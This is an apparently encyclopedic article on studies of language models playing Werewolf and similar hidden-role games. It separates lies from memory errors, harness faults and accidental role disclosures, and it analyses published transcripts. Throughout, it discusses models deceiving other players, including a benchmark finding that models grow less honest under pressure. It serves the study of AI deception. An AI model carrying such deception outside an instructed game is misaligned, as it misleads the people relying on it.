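# Errors mistaken for lies in Werewolf studies of language models

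## Werewolf and the difference between an error and a lie

Werewolf is a party game of hidden roles. A few players, the werewolves, know one another and kill other players at night. The rest do not know who the werewolves are and try to vote them out during the day. Dmitry Davidoff, then a psychology student at Moscow State University, devised the game in 1986 under the name Mafia, and Andrew Plotkin gave it its werewolf theme in 1997. Researchers now run it with language models (programs that write text by continuing the text they receive) as players, often to study deception. The game rewards lying, and the program that runs it can keep a complete log of roles, night actions, deaths, speeches and votes. Anyone can compare a player's statements with this log, called the *game record*.

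Language models say many false things in Werewolf. Some are lies told to win, and others are mistakes about who died, what happened in the night or what a role can do. A transcript often doesn't show which is which, so a study that counts every false statement as a lie may be including some memory errors.

### Roles, nights and days

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, used a seven-player version of Werewolf with two werewolves, two ordinary villagers, a seer, a guard and a witch. At night the werewolves agree on a victim. The seer picks one player and learns whether that player is a werewolf. The guard shields one player from the werewolves, but never the same player two nights in a row. The witch has an antidote, which saves the werewolves' victim, and a poison, which kills a player of her choice. She can use each once. Ordinary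 villagers do nothing at night. In the morning the survivors hear who has died, talk, and vote one player out. The werewolves form the *werewolf side* and everyone else forms the *honest side*. The honest side wins once no werewolf is left. The werewolves' winning condition varies between versions.

Players on the team called the "honest side" can still lie. Xu and colleagues saw seers and witches pretend to be plain villagers so that the werewolves would not single them out.

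Other studies use different roles. *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) and *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) both seat eight players: four villagers, two werewolves, a seer and a doctor who does the guard's job. Neither has a witch. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses Chinese competition games with twelve players, including a hunter who may shoot someone on dying and a "wolf king" with the same power. In these games, if the guard and the witch both save the same player on the same night, that player dies, which few newcomers would guess. A remark about what a role can do may therefore be correct in one version and false in another, and nobody can judge it without the rules the players were given.

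Players in Werewolf know different things about what happened at night. In a sample game that Xu and colleagues print in full, the program tells everyone at the start how many players hold each role, but tells only the two werewolves who their partner is. On the first night the werewolves attack Player 5, who is the guard and has protected itself. The seer checks Player 2 and learns that it is a werewolf. In the morning the players are told only that the night was peaceful and no one died. The werewolves know whom they attacked, the guard knows whom it protected, and the seer knows who one of the werewolves is, but the other three players know almost nothing about the night.

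### How a language model plays

A program takes the moderator's place. It assigns the roles, asks each role for its night action, works out who dies, and then calls on the living players to speak. It calls on a player by sending a model a prompt, which is a text to respond to. Xu and colleagues used an early ChatGPT model for all seven players. Their prompt contains the rules, the player's number and role, the fifteen most recent messages, some older messages that a scoring rule picks out as important (an elimination scores higher than a guess about someone's role), and a short summary of the situation that the model has just written. The prompt ends with an instruction to reason step by step and then give a speech of at most two sentences.

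Before speaking, a player produces *private reasoning*, which the program can store for the researchers. The other players receive only the speech. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a werewolf notes privately that Emma is defending it and is probably a villager, and says aloud that Raj's hesitation is suspicious.

A model in such a game knows the game only as text in its prompt. If the selected messages leave out a death, the player has no other record of it, and if the model's own summary gets a death wrong, later prompts may repeat the mistake as fact. Bailis and colleagues also have each player summarise the debate at the end of a round and feed the summaries back in later rounds. Werewolves are also instructed to deceive. The role prompts in *WOLF* require them to hide their identity and mislead the others, so a werewolf that lies well is following its instructions. Such a lie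 is evidence of skill at the game, but much weaker evidence that the model would deceive anyone who had not asked it to play.

### Five terms

A *false statement* is a public statement that the game record contradicts, whatever the reason. An *error* is a false statement that the speaker did not represent as false. A *lie* is a statement that the speaker represents as false and makes in order to get others to believe it.

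The definition of a lie stays close to the traditional one in philosophy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives as making a believed-false statement to another person with the intention that the other person believe it to be true. Read strictly, the traditional definition rules out lying to anything the speaker takes for a robot, so the one here says "others" because all seven players are programs. It also replaces "believes" with "represents" because people dispute whether language models believe anything. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of honesty in language models outside games, avoid that dispute by checking for consistency. They treat a model's answer to a factual question as its belief if nothing presses it to mislead and its answers to related questions agree. A lie is then a statement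 that contradicts the model's belief, made so that a listener will accept it, while an inaccuracy is a false belief.

On this account, a false statement is not necessarily a lie. In the encyclopedia's example, George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. The enemy has none, but George believes it does, so he has not lied. Xu and colleagues describe a harder case from Werewolf, in which a seer learns from its night check that Player 1 is a werewolf. During the day, it says that it noticed Player 1 talking a lot and that Player 1 may therefore be a werewolf. The seer could not have heard anyone talk at night, so it made up this reason. Xu and colleagues read the speech as a clever way to share the finding without revealing the seer's role. They may be right, but in their own sample game, a villager says on the first day that Player 1 was very quiet during the night.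 The villager had not heard anything either, and it had no finding to protect. If a model produces impossible observations when it has nothing to hide, the seer's impossible observation is weak evidence of deliberate deception.

The speaker's role also doesn't settle whether a statement is a lie. As Cui and colleagues write, "A wolf may state facts, and a villager may be mistaken."

The opposite mistake, missing a lie, is also possible because a lie need not be false. In a story by Sartre that the encyclopedia retells, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is untrue and says it to mislead them, but the comrade turns out to be there. On the traditional definition he lied, although a fact-check would mark his statement as true. A werewolf who is confused about who voted for whom could likewise lie by saying something that happens to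 be true.

*Deception* is broader than lying. It means causing or trying to cause a false belief, whether through lies, true but misleading statements, or misleading silence. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* similarly counts true but misleading statements and the deliberate withholding of information as deception rather than lying. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend John asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him last night. A werewolf can easily deceive in the same way, by correctly pointing out that a villager voted to exile an innocent player and leaving out that it cast the same vote. Of the four kinds of deception that Agarwal and colleagues distinguish (omission, distortion, misdirection and fabrication), only fabrication has to contain anything false.

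It is not well known how much of the deception in Werewolf takes these quieter forms, but there is some evidence from a similar game. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*, in which hidden impostors kill crewmates and then try to avoid suspicion in meetings. The deceptive speech they found was mostly equivocation, vague or hedged talk that leaves the speaker a way out, and outright falsification was rare. All their players ran on one model family, Llama 3.2, so the proportions may not hold for other models, let alone for Werewolf, where falsely claiming to be the seer is a standard move. Still, a researcher who searched only for contradictions with the game record would have missed most of the deception they counted.

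These studies usually use *hallucination* to mean model output that contradicts or invents game facts. It is best treated as a kind of error, though authors define its limits differently. Xu and colleagues sensibly exclude speech that contradicts the speaker's role, and also invented grounds for an accusation, because human players do both on purpose. They reserve the word for output that makes no sense as a move, as when a villager claims to have "verified" another player (only the seer can), or when the guard, asked whom to protect, answers that it chooses to kill Player 1. They are too generous, though, in saying that camouflage cannot count as hallucination if the player produced it after a full round of private reasoning, because a player can reason at length, and well, from a death that it has misremembered.

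The formulas in *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), a study of lying outside games, show how easily the two notions run together:

$$P(\text{hallucination}) = 1 - P(\text{truth})$$

$$P(\text{lying}) = 1 - P(\text{truth} \mid \text{lying intent})$$

Both formulas count untrue answers. They differ only in that the second requires the model to have been given a reason to lie. The second formula measures lying only if the model knows the right answer, and the study limits its definition to questions where it does. Statements in a Werewolf game are not limited in this way. A werewolf has a reason to lie throughout the game, so the second formula would count every death it misremembers and every speech it confuses with another as a lie.

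### Why it matters which is which

To lie usefully in Werewolf, a player has to keep track of what happened, what the others know about it, and which false belief would help its side. A lie is therefore evidence of strategic behaviour, while an error is evidence of nearly the opposite, weak memory or comprehension. A study that counts errors as lies may report that a model deceives often when the model simply cannot follow the game.

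Counting errors and lies together can also hide change over time. Ren and colleagues compared 27 models, none later than early 2025, and found that models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). Their test avoids open role-play and fictional settings, so we can't use it to predict how models behave in Werewolf. If the same pattern held there, newer models would make fewer errors and tell more lies, and the total number of false statements might hardly change.

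### An invented game

The following invented game has the same mix of roles as the game of Xu and colleagues. P1 and P2 are werewolves, P3 is the seer, P4 is the guard, P5 is the witch, and P6 and P7 are villagers. The witch uses neither potion. The werewolves win when they equal the honest side in number. (Xu and colleagues describe a rule under which the werewolves need only eliminate the ordinary villagers. Under that rule, this game would end with the first day's vote.)

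| When | What the game record holds | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Night 1 | P1 and P2 kill P6 | Everyone hears in the morning that P6 is dead |
| Night 1 | P3 checks P2 and finds a werewolf | P3 (P1 and P2 knew already) |
| Day 1 | P4 speaks in the discussion | All living players |
| Day 1 | The players vote out P7 | Everyone |
| Night 2 | P1 and P2 attack P3, whom P4 is guarding; nobody dies | P1 and P2 know their target and P4 knows whom it guarded; everyone hears that nobody died |

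On day 2 five players are left, two of them werewolves. In the course of the discussion these five statements come up:

(a) P1: "P6 was voted out."

(b) P1: "I am the seer and P4 is a werewolf."

(c) P5: "P7 died in the night."

(d) P2: "As a werewolf, I suspect P4."

(e) P1: "P4 said nothing yesterday."

Three of the five come from P1, who has a strong motive to mislead the other players. P1 also has to keep track of the same two nights and a day of transcript as P5.

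## Reported errors about deaths, night events, rules and win conditions

Most of the published examples come from three studies. Xu and colleagues ran their games in 2023 on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and print one in full. Du and Zhang (2024), in *Helmsman of the Masses?*, used two werewolves, three villagers, a seer and a guard, and made one player the sheriff, who decides the speaking order and sums up each discussion. Most of their players ran on GLM-3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Du and Zhang print two games, one with a human player. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Verbal Werewolf*, built a version, run mainly on DeepSeek-V3, in which the players speak in cloned celebrity voices.

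These studies list only a few errors and give no error rates. The three printed games are a better source because they show each speaker's role and what it had heard, and they contain many mistakes that the studies do not discuss. GPT-3.5 and GLM-3 are long out of date, so their mistakes are useful for recognising kinds of error and tracing causes, but are poor evidence of how often current models make mistakes.

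### Deaths, votes and other past events

The most obvious error is treating a dead player as alive. In the second game that Du and Zhang print, a human played a werewolf against six GLM-3 players. On day 2 the players voted out Player 3, a villager. On day 3 only the human, the guard and one other villager were left, and both GLM-3 players said that the group should keep observing Player 3. Neither had anything to gain from watching a dead player. Both also had the information that Player 3 was out, because Du and Zhang's prompt lists the remaining players above all other information about the game.

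Xu and colleagues report that gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 made the same mistake when they removed the important older messages from the prompt, and that players also forgot roles that others had revealed. The game they print contains similar errors even though the prompts included those messages. On day 5 a villager says that four players are left when there are five. In the same discussion the witch says that she used her antidote last night, but she had used it two nights earlier, and the moderator had just announced a death.

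Players also invent what a death revealed. On the second night of that game, the witch poisoned Player 1, who was a werewolf. The moderator announced the death but not the role. Player 3, a villager, opened the discussion by saying it had observed that Player 1 was not a werewolf. This was false, and a villager had no way of observing another player's role. If Player 1's partner had said the same thing, it would have looked like a werewolf protecting its dead teammate's reputation.

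Players also make mistakes about votes and elections. On day 5, Player 7 accused Player 6 of passing in the previous votes. Player 6 had passed in three of the four, but had voted against Player 7 on day 3. In Du and Zhang's game with the human, a villager thanked Player 2 for electing it sheriff, although the moderator had told everyone the day before that Player 2 was the sheriff.

### Speech and silence

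In Du and Zhang's study, eight students each played five games against GLM-3. Some later complained that the models accused players of silence before those players had had a turn. In a printed example, Player 6 speaks first on day 1 and finds Player 5's silence suspicious, although Player 5 has not yet had a turn. The model probably mistook the absence of text for a refusal to talk.

In another example, a player claiming to be the seer defends its silence "last night", as if players could talk at night. The villager in Xu and colleagues' game, played by a different model, had made the same mistake in finding Player 1 quiet during the night.

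In Du and Zhang's other printed game, where GLM-3 played every seat, two players made similar false statements about silence. On day 1, Player 1 said nothing on its turn. Player 2, the guard, then said that Player 1 had been silent "yesterday", although this was the first day. Player 3, a werewolf, said that both Player 1 and Player 2 had been silent yesterday, although Player 2 had just spoken. The players voted out Player 2 that same day. Du and Zhang treat both statements as hallucinations. The guard had no reason to mislead anyone and had just made much the same mistake, so Player 3's statement may also have been a mistake, even though it looks like a successful lie on its own. The printed game does not include the players' private reasoning, so nobody can tell from the transcript whether Player 3 lied.

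Researchers can also see an error where there is none. In the game with the human, a GLM-3 werewolf said on day 1 that Player 7's statement seemed too calculated, as if Player 7 were trying too hard to convince the others. Du and Zhang count this as a hallucination because Player 7 had not yet spoken in the discussion. However, Player 7 had given a campaign speech in the sheriff election shortly before, and the remark fits that speech well.

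### Powers and identities

In Xu and colleagues' appendix, a villager who claims to have "verified" a werewolf begins with the words "As the villager". This would be a hopeless lie, because villagers can't verify anyone. A liar who wanted people to believe in the check would have claimed to be the seer. The statement is therefore one of the few that a reader can classify as an error with some confidence from the words alone.

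The player who chose to kill Player 1 when asked whom to protect is harder to judge, because Xu and colleagues do not name its role. The guard is the natural reading, but their moderator sometimes puts the guard's question to the witch, and a witch can kill. (A night action is not a public statement, so strictly it can't be a false statement, but the same confusion about powers may lie behind both.)

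Some models lose track of which player they are. Du and Zhang quote a Player 7 who complains that another player has accused "player_7 and me". In the game with the human, this kind of confusion seems to have decided the result. On day 2 Player 7, a villager, repeated Player 1's speech word for word, including the promise to keep an eye on Players 3 and 7, and so named itself as a suspect. On day 3, with three players left, the guard voted against the werewolf, while the werewolf and Player 7 both voted against Player 7. If Player 7 had voted against the werewolf, as it did on day 2, the honest side would have won. A reader who saw only the votes might conclude that the villager had betrayed its team on purpose.

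### Invented context

Other errors come from using facts from outside the game. Fan and colleagues named their players after celebrities and assigned roles at random, so a player's fame was no evidence of their role. DeepSeek-V3-0324 still treated Jack Ma as suspicious because he is a prominent businessman and Donald Trump as untrustworthy because of his political background, while it portrayed the singer Jay Chou as less suspicious. These errors continued after Fan and colleagues adjusted the prompt to prevent them. They were rarer with an earlier version of DeepSeek-V3 and with ChatGPT 4o, even without the adjusted prompt, so newer releases of a model aren't always less prone to a given error.

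They also found that when they broke off a game during the first night and immediately started another, the model sometimes returned text from the old game. They could not reproduce this with a small model on their own machine, and concluded that the provider's server was reusing stored answers to similar prompts. The provider does not document any such behaviour, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, a player could report events from a different game without any recall error by the model.

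### How the errors arise

The first cause is that the player receives only part of the history. Xu and colleagues cut it because the models of 2023 accepted only short inputs. With seven players alive, seven speeches and seven votes make fourteen messages, so the fifteen recent messages in the prompt cover about a day at most. The scoring rule for older messages gave 5 points for a message that tells the player its role, 4 for an elimination, 3 for a revealed or suspected role, 2 for the use of a potion and 1 for everything else. An old vote would normally score 1 and be among the first messages dropped, which may be why Player 7 overlooked Player 6's vote on day 3. Du and Zhang's program instead deletes, after each round, any speech that the model did not cite as evidence in its own reasoning.

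Summaries meant to make up for missing information also add mistakes. Before each speech or action, Xu and colleagues had the model pick five questions from a fixed list, such as what its role is and who has revealed theirs, and ask two more. The program searched the player's memory for messages relevant to each question, and the model answered from those. If the messages held no direct answer, the model was told to infer one from the context, which encouraged it to guess. The model then wrote its summary partly from these answers, and the program stored the summary in the memory it searched for later questions. A wrong guess on day 2 could therefore be retrieved on day 4 as if it were something that had happened.

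A summary may also replace an event with an opinion of it. *Enhancing Consistency of Werewolf AI through Dialogue Summarization and Persona Information* (2026) includes a summary in which one player "struggled to provide concrete evidence" of its role. A model that receives this summary instead of the dialogue can't check whether the player struggled.

Players also repeat one another's false claims. On day 2 of Xu and colleagues' game, the villager wrongly said that the dead Player 1 was not a werewolf. The seer then announced that Player 2 was a werewolf and that at least two werewolves must therefore remain. The game started with only two werewolves, so the seer's conclusion could be true only if Player 1 was innocent. The seer had never checked Player 1 and most likely got the idea from the villager's speech. The next day, the honest players were still looking for a second werewolf, who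 was already dead. The guard and then the seer also repeated the inexact claim about Player 6's votes almost word for word.

Du and Zhang tried to guard against this by having each player rate how much it trusted the others. The program then listed trusted players' speeches as information that might be true and the rest as information that might be false. But the rating applies to the speaker rather than to each claim, so a trusted player's honest mistakes are also listed as possibly true.

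Du and Zhang suspect that models also make mistakes because they rely on rules from other versions of the game, learned in training, instead of the rules in the prompt. They used yes-or-no questions to test models on the rules of their version. GPT-4 answered 85% correctly, GLM-3 76%, and the small model ChatGLM3-6B 58%, where guessing would give about half. These scores show that models misunderstood the rules, but not that knowledge of other versions caused the errors. The explanation is still plausible because the versions differ. In the five-player game of *Enhancing Consistency*, one player is "possessed" and belongs to the werewolf side without being a werewolf. A model used to the ordinary game would infer that anyone who is not a werewolf is an ally, which can be wrong here.

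Finally, some errors begin with the program that runs the game. Xu and colleagues print a complete example of how a player produces one response, which starts with the moderator asking the witch whom she will protect tonight, a question meant for the guard. In her preparatory notes, the witch correctly states that it is night and that she has poison, and decides to keep the poison until she knows more. She then answers, "I vote to kill Player 1," although voting takes place during the day. Her answer matches neither the question nor her plan, but the question had no right answer. In their full game, the moderator tells the last werewolf to inform its teammates of its choice after its only teammate has died, and gives it a list of living players that omits Player 6, who was alive.

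Du and Zhang's program misinforms players more seriously. To compare models fairly, they let the program appoint the sheriff in their simulations, but it told the players that the choice had followed a discussion and a vote, neither of which had taken place. In the printed simulation, one player then wonders whether werewolves influenced the vote, and the guard says that three players supported the sheriff, although two of them had just criticised him and the third had not yet spoken. The false announcement may also explain the puzzling remarks about who was silent "yesterday", since players who believed there had been an earlier discussion could reasonably conclude that Player 1 had said nothing in it.

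When a model's answer did not have the required format, the same program showed the other players a message that the player "said nothing". Some of the silences in the printed games may therefore have been formatting errors. In the game with the human, the others attacked Player 3 for its silence on day 1 and voted it out on day 2. When asked to explain, Player 3 called its silence a strategic move to gather information. If the silence was a technical fault, Player 3 made up a motive for something it never decided to do. The task list for role guesses also wrongly includes "Doctor", a role that does not exist in this game, and omits the guard.

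Such faults may be common. *WereWolf-Plus* (2025) reports that existing Werewolf programs break the official rules and contain errors of logic and record-keeping. The paper presents a replacement, which is a motive for finding fault, but the printed transcripts support the claim. The game record can also be wrong. In Du and Zhang's simulation, it repeats the day 1 votes under day 2, where they eliminate a player who was already gone.

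### Different ways to win

The werewolves' winning condition varies between studies, and sometimes within one paper. In the main text of Xu and colleagues, the werewolves have to eliminate all the villagers, and the honest side needs at least one living villager at the end. The prompt given to their players instead tells werewolves to kill every player who is not a werewolf. Du and Zhang let the werewolves win as soon as they equal the other players in number, as do Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) in the nine-player game of *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*. A rule common in Chinese play lets the werewolves win by killing either all the ordinary villagers or all the players with special roles.

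The invented game from the previous section shows how much depends on the rule. On day 2, the surviving players are the two werewolves P1 and P2, the seer P3, the guard P4 and the witch P5, who still has both potions. The two ordinary villagers are dead.

| The werewolves win when they have | Where the rule appears | What they still need with these five players |
|---|---|---|
| killed everyone who is not a werewolf | the players' prompt in Xu and colleagues | three more deaths |
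| equalled the honest side in number | Du and Zhang; Gao and colleagues | one more death |
| killed all ordinary villagers | the main text of Xu and colleagues | nothing, the game is over |
| killed all ordinary villagers or all special roles | common in Chinese play | nothing, the game is over |

Suppose that the werewolves win once they equal the other players in number, as in the original example, and that the moderator reveals the role of anyone voted out. P1 has falsely claimed to be the seer and accused P4. P4 tells the others to vote it out, because its role will then prove that P1 lied and the witch can poison P1 that night. This might be a good trade if the werewolves had to kill everyone. Under the actual rule, the vote leaves two werewolves against two others, so the werewolves win before the witch can act, and P4 looks like a traitor in the transcript.

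A werewolf with the same misunderstanding can look cunning. For example, P3 might reveal that it is the real seer and that P2 is a werewolf, and P1 might then vote against P2, its own partner. If P1 thinks that three more deaths are needed, it may sacrifice P2 to win the trust that a long game requires. In fact, the two werewolves needed only one honest player's vote for a majority against P4, which would have finished the game that day. A researcher might record P1's vote as sophisticated deception when P1 had the rule wrong. The sacrifice could also be sound play, if no honest player would have voted with the werewolves. The vote looks the same in both cases, which can be told apart only by how P1 understood the rule.

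Competent play doesn't prove that a player has understood the winning condition. In *Objective Misalignment in LLM-based Multi Agent Social Deception Game*, researchers gave some Werewolf players goals that could conflict with their team's. These players remained coherent and adaptable, and often achieved their own goals. A player that has misread the winning condition might pursue the wrong goal just as capably.

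There is little direct evidence of such misreadings. Xu and colleagues, Du and Zhang, and Fan and colleagues all list errors, but none lists a player stating the wrong winning condition. This is weak evidence that players know the rule, since they seldom have a reason to state it. The closest case is in Xu and colleagues' game, where the last werewolf, after the vote that eliminated it and ended the game, congratulated the others on their victory and wished them luck in the rest of the game. It may have misunderstood what its elimination meant, or it may only have been using a stock polite phrase.

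Researchers also have trouble with these rules. Du and Zhang include a test question on whether the werewolves win if all villagers are eliminated, and the answer they accept is no. That is right if one werewolf remains against the seer and the guard. But if both werewolves are alive when the last of the three villagers is eliminated, at most the seer and the guard remain against them, so the werewolves have at least equal numbers and have won. Fan and colleagues avoid the difficulty by leaving the rule out of their sample prompt, which instructs a werewolf to make sure that its side wins but doesn't explain what winning requires. A model given that prompt has to rely on whichever version of the rule it has learned.

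### What has changed since 2024

There are fewer error reports on models from 2025 and 2026, and much of the visible progress is in the programs that run the games. *Game Arena* (2026) gives each player a current list of who is alive, the results of earlier votes, the information its role allows, and a chronological log of every event it has observed. This removes several causes of GPT-3.5's errors. Others remain because the program still shortens the text when it grows too long, and the log includes the model's own earlier reasoning, so a mistaken thought can return. Longer inputs won't eliminate summaries either, since *Enhancing Consistency* uses them partly because sending the full dialogue takes more time and money.

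The models themselves do seem to follow the rules better. Fan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 kept to its role and used its powers sensibly, while smaller or compressed models repeated generic remarks, failed to adapt when the state of the game changed and often forgot their special abilities, but they give no counts. In 200 of Gao and colleagues' games, deepseek-chat made 11,724 decisions, and the program had to replace only 28 (0.24%) with a safe legal move. The program lists the legal kinds of action before each decision, which makes the task easier. It also checks only whether a move is legal, so a legal speech about the wrong death would not be among the 28.

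Players can also make mistakes while following the rules. Gao and colleagues ran another 200 games without giving players the running estimates of who might be a werewolf that their program can supply. The witch used her poison in 29 of these games and hit her own side 22 times, or 76% of the time. At the start of a game, five of the eight other players are on her side, so a random choice would hit an ally about 63% of the time. The witch did no better than that, though with only 29 cases she didn't do clearly worse. Her results are about what one would expect from guessing, even though poisoning an ally can make her look like a traitor.

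## Players who give away their own role by accident

A player can also hurt its own side by saying something true. In the invented game, the werewolf P2 says, "As a werewolf, I suspect P4." If P2 did not mean to admit its role, this is an *accidental disclosure*, in which a player unintentionally reveals its own hidden role in public. Because the admission is true, checking it against the game record won't expose the slip, and it isn't an error as defined earlier, which has to be false. The rest of the sentence is a lie, because P2 knows that P1 is the only other werewolf and so can't honestly suspect P4. A study that looks only for falsehoods would record the lie but miss the admission that undermined it.

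### From private reasoning into speech

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe this slip in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*. (Xu, Wang and colleagues are a different team, whose player they adapted as one of their opponents.) Their games have seven players, two of them werewolves, and their players run on GPT-3.5. A werewolf has to reason as a werewolf but speak as if it had a different role. Xu, Yu and colleagues think this mismatch sometimes confuses the model, so the player reveals its werewolf reasoning when it speaks.

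Their prompt shows how this could happen. It addresses the model by its player number and role, and asks for a single reply with private reasoning first and then a statement for everyone. A model playing a werewolf therefore writes its speech as the continuation of a passage from the werewolf's point of view. In one printed example, the private reasoning begins, "As a Werewolf, my goal is to eliminate the Seer, Doctor, and Villagers". P2's statement opens with the same three words. Honest players can safely open a public speech with "As a Villager", so a werewolf can give itself away just by following that habit and naming its real role.

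This explanation is plausible, but Xu, Yu and colleagues did not test it. They suggest, but did not try, producing the reasoning and the speech in two separate calls to the model, which would test the explanation as well as remedy the problem.

The researchers had the model write three candidate statements for the werewolf, each meant to follow a different strategy, and used a small network to pick one. They trained this network by reinforcement learning, which rewards choices that lead to wins. A confession usually loses the game for a werewolf, so the network should learn to avoid candidates that contain one, but it can't help if all three do.

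They say this greatly reduced accidental disclosures but give no rate before or after. The closest figures are win rates. Werewolves won 61% of games when the language model made all their choices, 66% when the network chose their night actions and votes, and 70% when it chose their statements too. The last increase may reflect fewer accidental disclosures or better lies. It could also be chance, as the margins given with these figures are 3 to 5 points.

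### Cover stories that fall apart

Their other failure is an inconsistent *cover story*, the false role and history that a player maintains over several turns. For example, a werewolf claims on day 1 to be the doctor, then says on day 2 that it has no information from the night. A real doctor would at least know whom it had chosen to protect, so the remark fits an ordinary villager better.

Both statements are lies, because the werewolf is not the doctor and knows whom its side attacked. It has lost track of the first lie by the time it tells the second. A researcher should count both as lies and record the contradiction separately, as a sign that the player lies badly. Xu, Yu and colleagues say that choosing among several candidates helps here too, but they again give no figure.

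The contradiction is not conclusive. The doctor never learns anyone's role, so a real doctor might also say that it had no information, meaning nothing useful. Honest players also contradict their own histories, like the witch in the earlier printed game who gave the wrong night for her antidote. The evidence would be stronger if the supposed doctor could not name the player it had protected, or named one who was already dead.

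### How often werewolves expose themselves

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, come closer to measuring the problem. They took about 400 speaking turns from 300 recorded games between humans, each with nine players, including three werewolves. Five systems each wrote a speech for every turn. Ten people who knew the game well then ranked the speeches and marked those with obvious errors, without knowing which system had written each one.

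Two of the systems were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, given summaries of the earlier speeches. Two more combined these models with a "Thinker", a network trained on human games and on games against copies of itself. The Thinker selects what a speech will claim, for example that the speaker is the seer and Player 8 is a werewolf, and the language model writes the speech. The fifth system used the Thinker with a much smaller language model that Wu and colleagues had trained further on human Werewolf speeches.

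| System | Werewolf speeches without an obvious error | Same figure for the other roles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with summaries | 24.8% | 81.8–93.8% |
| GPT-3.5 with the Thinker | 28.6% | 96.9–100% |
| GPT-4 with summaries | 66.7% | 90.6–100% |
| GPT-4 with the Thinker | 96.2% | 100% |
| Small trained model with the Thinker | 96.2% | 90.6–100% |

Raters found errors in three quarters of GPT-3.5's werewolf speeches. The errors they looked for included "I am a Werewolf", but also a seer claiming to have poisoned someone and a call to vote for a player who had already left the game. Wu and colleagues cite these results as evidence that models expose themselves or their allies, but the results give only one combined figure per role. They don't show how often a werewolf betrayed itself, betrayed a partner, or just got a rule wrong.

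Players in the other roles have no werewolf identity to hide, so their error rate provides a rough baseline. The baseline is most useful for GPT-3.5 with the Thinker, which made obvious errors in 71.4% of its speeches as a werewolf and at most 3.1% of its speeches in any other role. Nearly all its werewolf errors therefore had something to do with being a werewolf. Some may have been botched lies, such as a false seer claiming the witch's powers, but Wu and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to werewolves accidentally revealing themselves. GPT-4 without the Thinker made obvious errors in a third of its werewolf speeches and at most 9.4% of its speeches in any other role.

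The Thinker gave GPT-3.5 a ready-made claim to present, and the prompt advised it not to incriminate itself, yet its werewolf score hardly improved. GPT-3.5's main problem seems to have been sticking to a false identity, rather than thinking of using one, which fits the explanation that Xu, Yu and colleagues propose. With the same kind of help, GPT-4 and the much smaller model almost stopped making obvious errors. The smaller model's result suggests that training on human speeches can make up for size.

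Both GPT models date from 2023. Fan and colleagues observed that DeepSeek-V3 kept to its role, which suggests that such slips may have become rarer since then.

### Leaks in Secret Hitler

Newer evidence comes from Secret Hitler, another hidden-role game. In the five-player version, three liberals face a fascist and Hitler, who know each other's roles. The players repeatedly elect a president and a chancellor, who pass liberal or fascist policies. The fascist side wins by passing six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor once three have passed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, Bauer (2026) tested five openly available models with 12 to 70 billion parameters: two Gemma 3 models, Llama 3.3, Qwen 3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Each played at least 100 games against four simple programs that choose their moves from reputation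 scores.

Bauer concludes that models struggle to sustain deception and frequently reveal hidden information. But in his results section, he reports only that private reasoning occasionally appears in the public chat, especially with Qwen 3, and he gives no count.

Some of these leaks have a different cause from the one Xu, Yu and colleagues propose. Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 write long reasoning before they answer, and a marker shows where the reasoning ends. If the program cuts the reasoning off for length before the marker, it can treat the reasoning as the player's message and publish it. In that case, the model has not confused its two roles, because it never addressed this text to the other players.

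Bauer does measure how well players stay hidden. After each round, another language model reads the messages and actions so far and guesses the player's role. The score is the average over all $N$ guesses:

$$\text{Deception Retention Rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if the guess is "liberal" or "unknown", 0 if it is the correct role, and 0.5 if it confuses the fascist with Hitler. Scores fell as games went on, and the models that reason at length did worse than the others. But a player's votes and policies also give it away, so it can lose points without saying anything revealing. A player that says very little can also score well because the guesser answers "unknown". The score therefore doesn't measure how often players reveal their roles by accident.

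### Mistaking a slip for honesty or for a bluff

A werewolf that announces its role usually loses votes and games. A researcher who sees only the losses may conclude that the model is too honest to deceive well. Bauer similarly suggests that training for honesty and cooperation conflicts with the fascist role, and he calls the models' poor play an encouraging sign for AI safety. Four of the five models did win less often as the fascist (24% to 48%) than experienced humans playing one another (58%).

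As Hitler, however, all five models won 80% to 97% of their games, compared with 55% for the humans. Hitler also has to hide, so the models could at least keep a secret identity, though their opponents were simple programs. Bauer reasonably replies that Hitler can win just by being agreeable, which models learn in training, while the fascist has to manipulate people actively. But if a model writes a deceptive plan and then accidentally publishes it, its loss is evidence of clumsiness, not honesty. Without a count of the leaks, nobody can tell how much of the weak fascist play they explain. A first step would be to compare the fascist's win rate in games with and without a leak.

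The distinction between accidental disclosure and honesty matters most for models that reason at length. These models score low on staying hidden, which Bauer attributes to wordiness and to reasoning that leaks into their speech. If he is right, the low scores don't show that reasoning makes models more honest, and fixing the program that separates reasoning from speech could make the same models look much more deceptive.

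Win rates can also hide the problem. In Wu and colleagues' games between models, werewolves using GPT-3.5 with the Thinker won 75.8% of the time, and werewolves using GPT-4 with summaries won 71.9%, although raters had found far more obvious errors in the GPT-3.5 speeches. The comparison is loose, since the Thinker also chooses votes and night actions, and teammates could run on different systems. Still, a confession only hurts if the other players act on it, and language models may not. In games with humans, Wu and colleagues used only the two systems with the best werewolf scores and filtered their speeches, after finding that werewolves who exposed themselves spoiled the game for the human participants.

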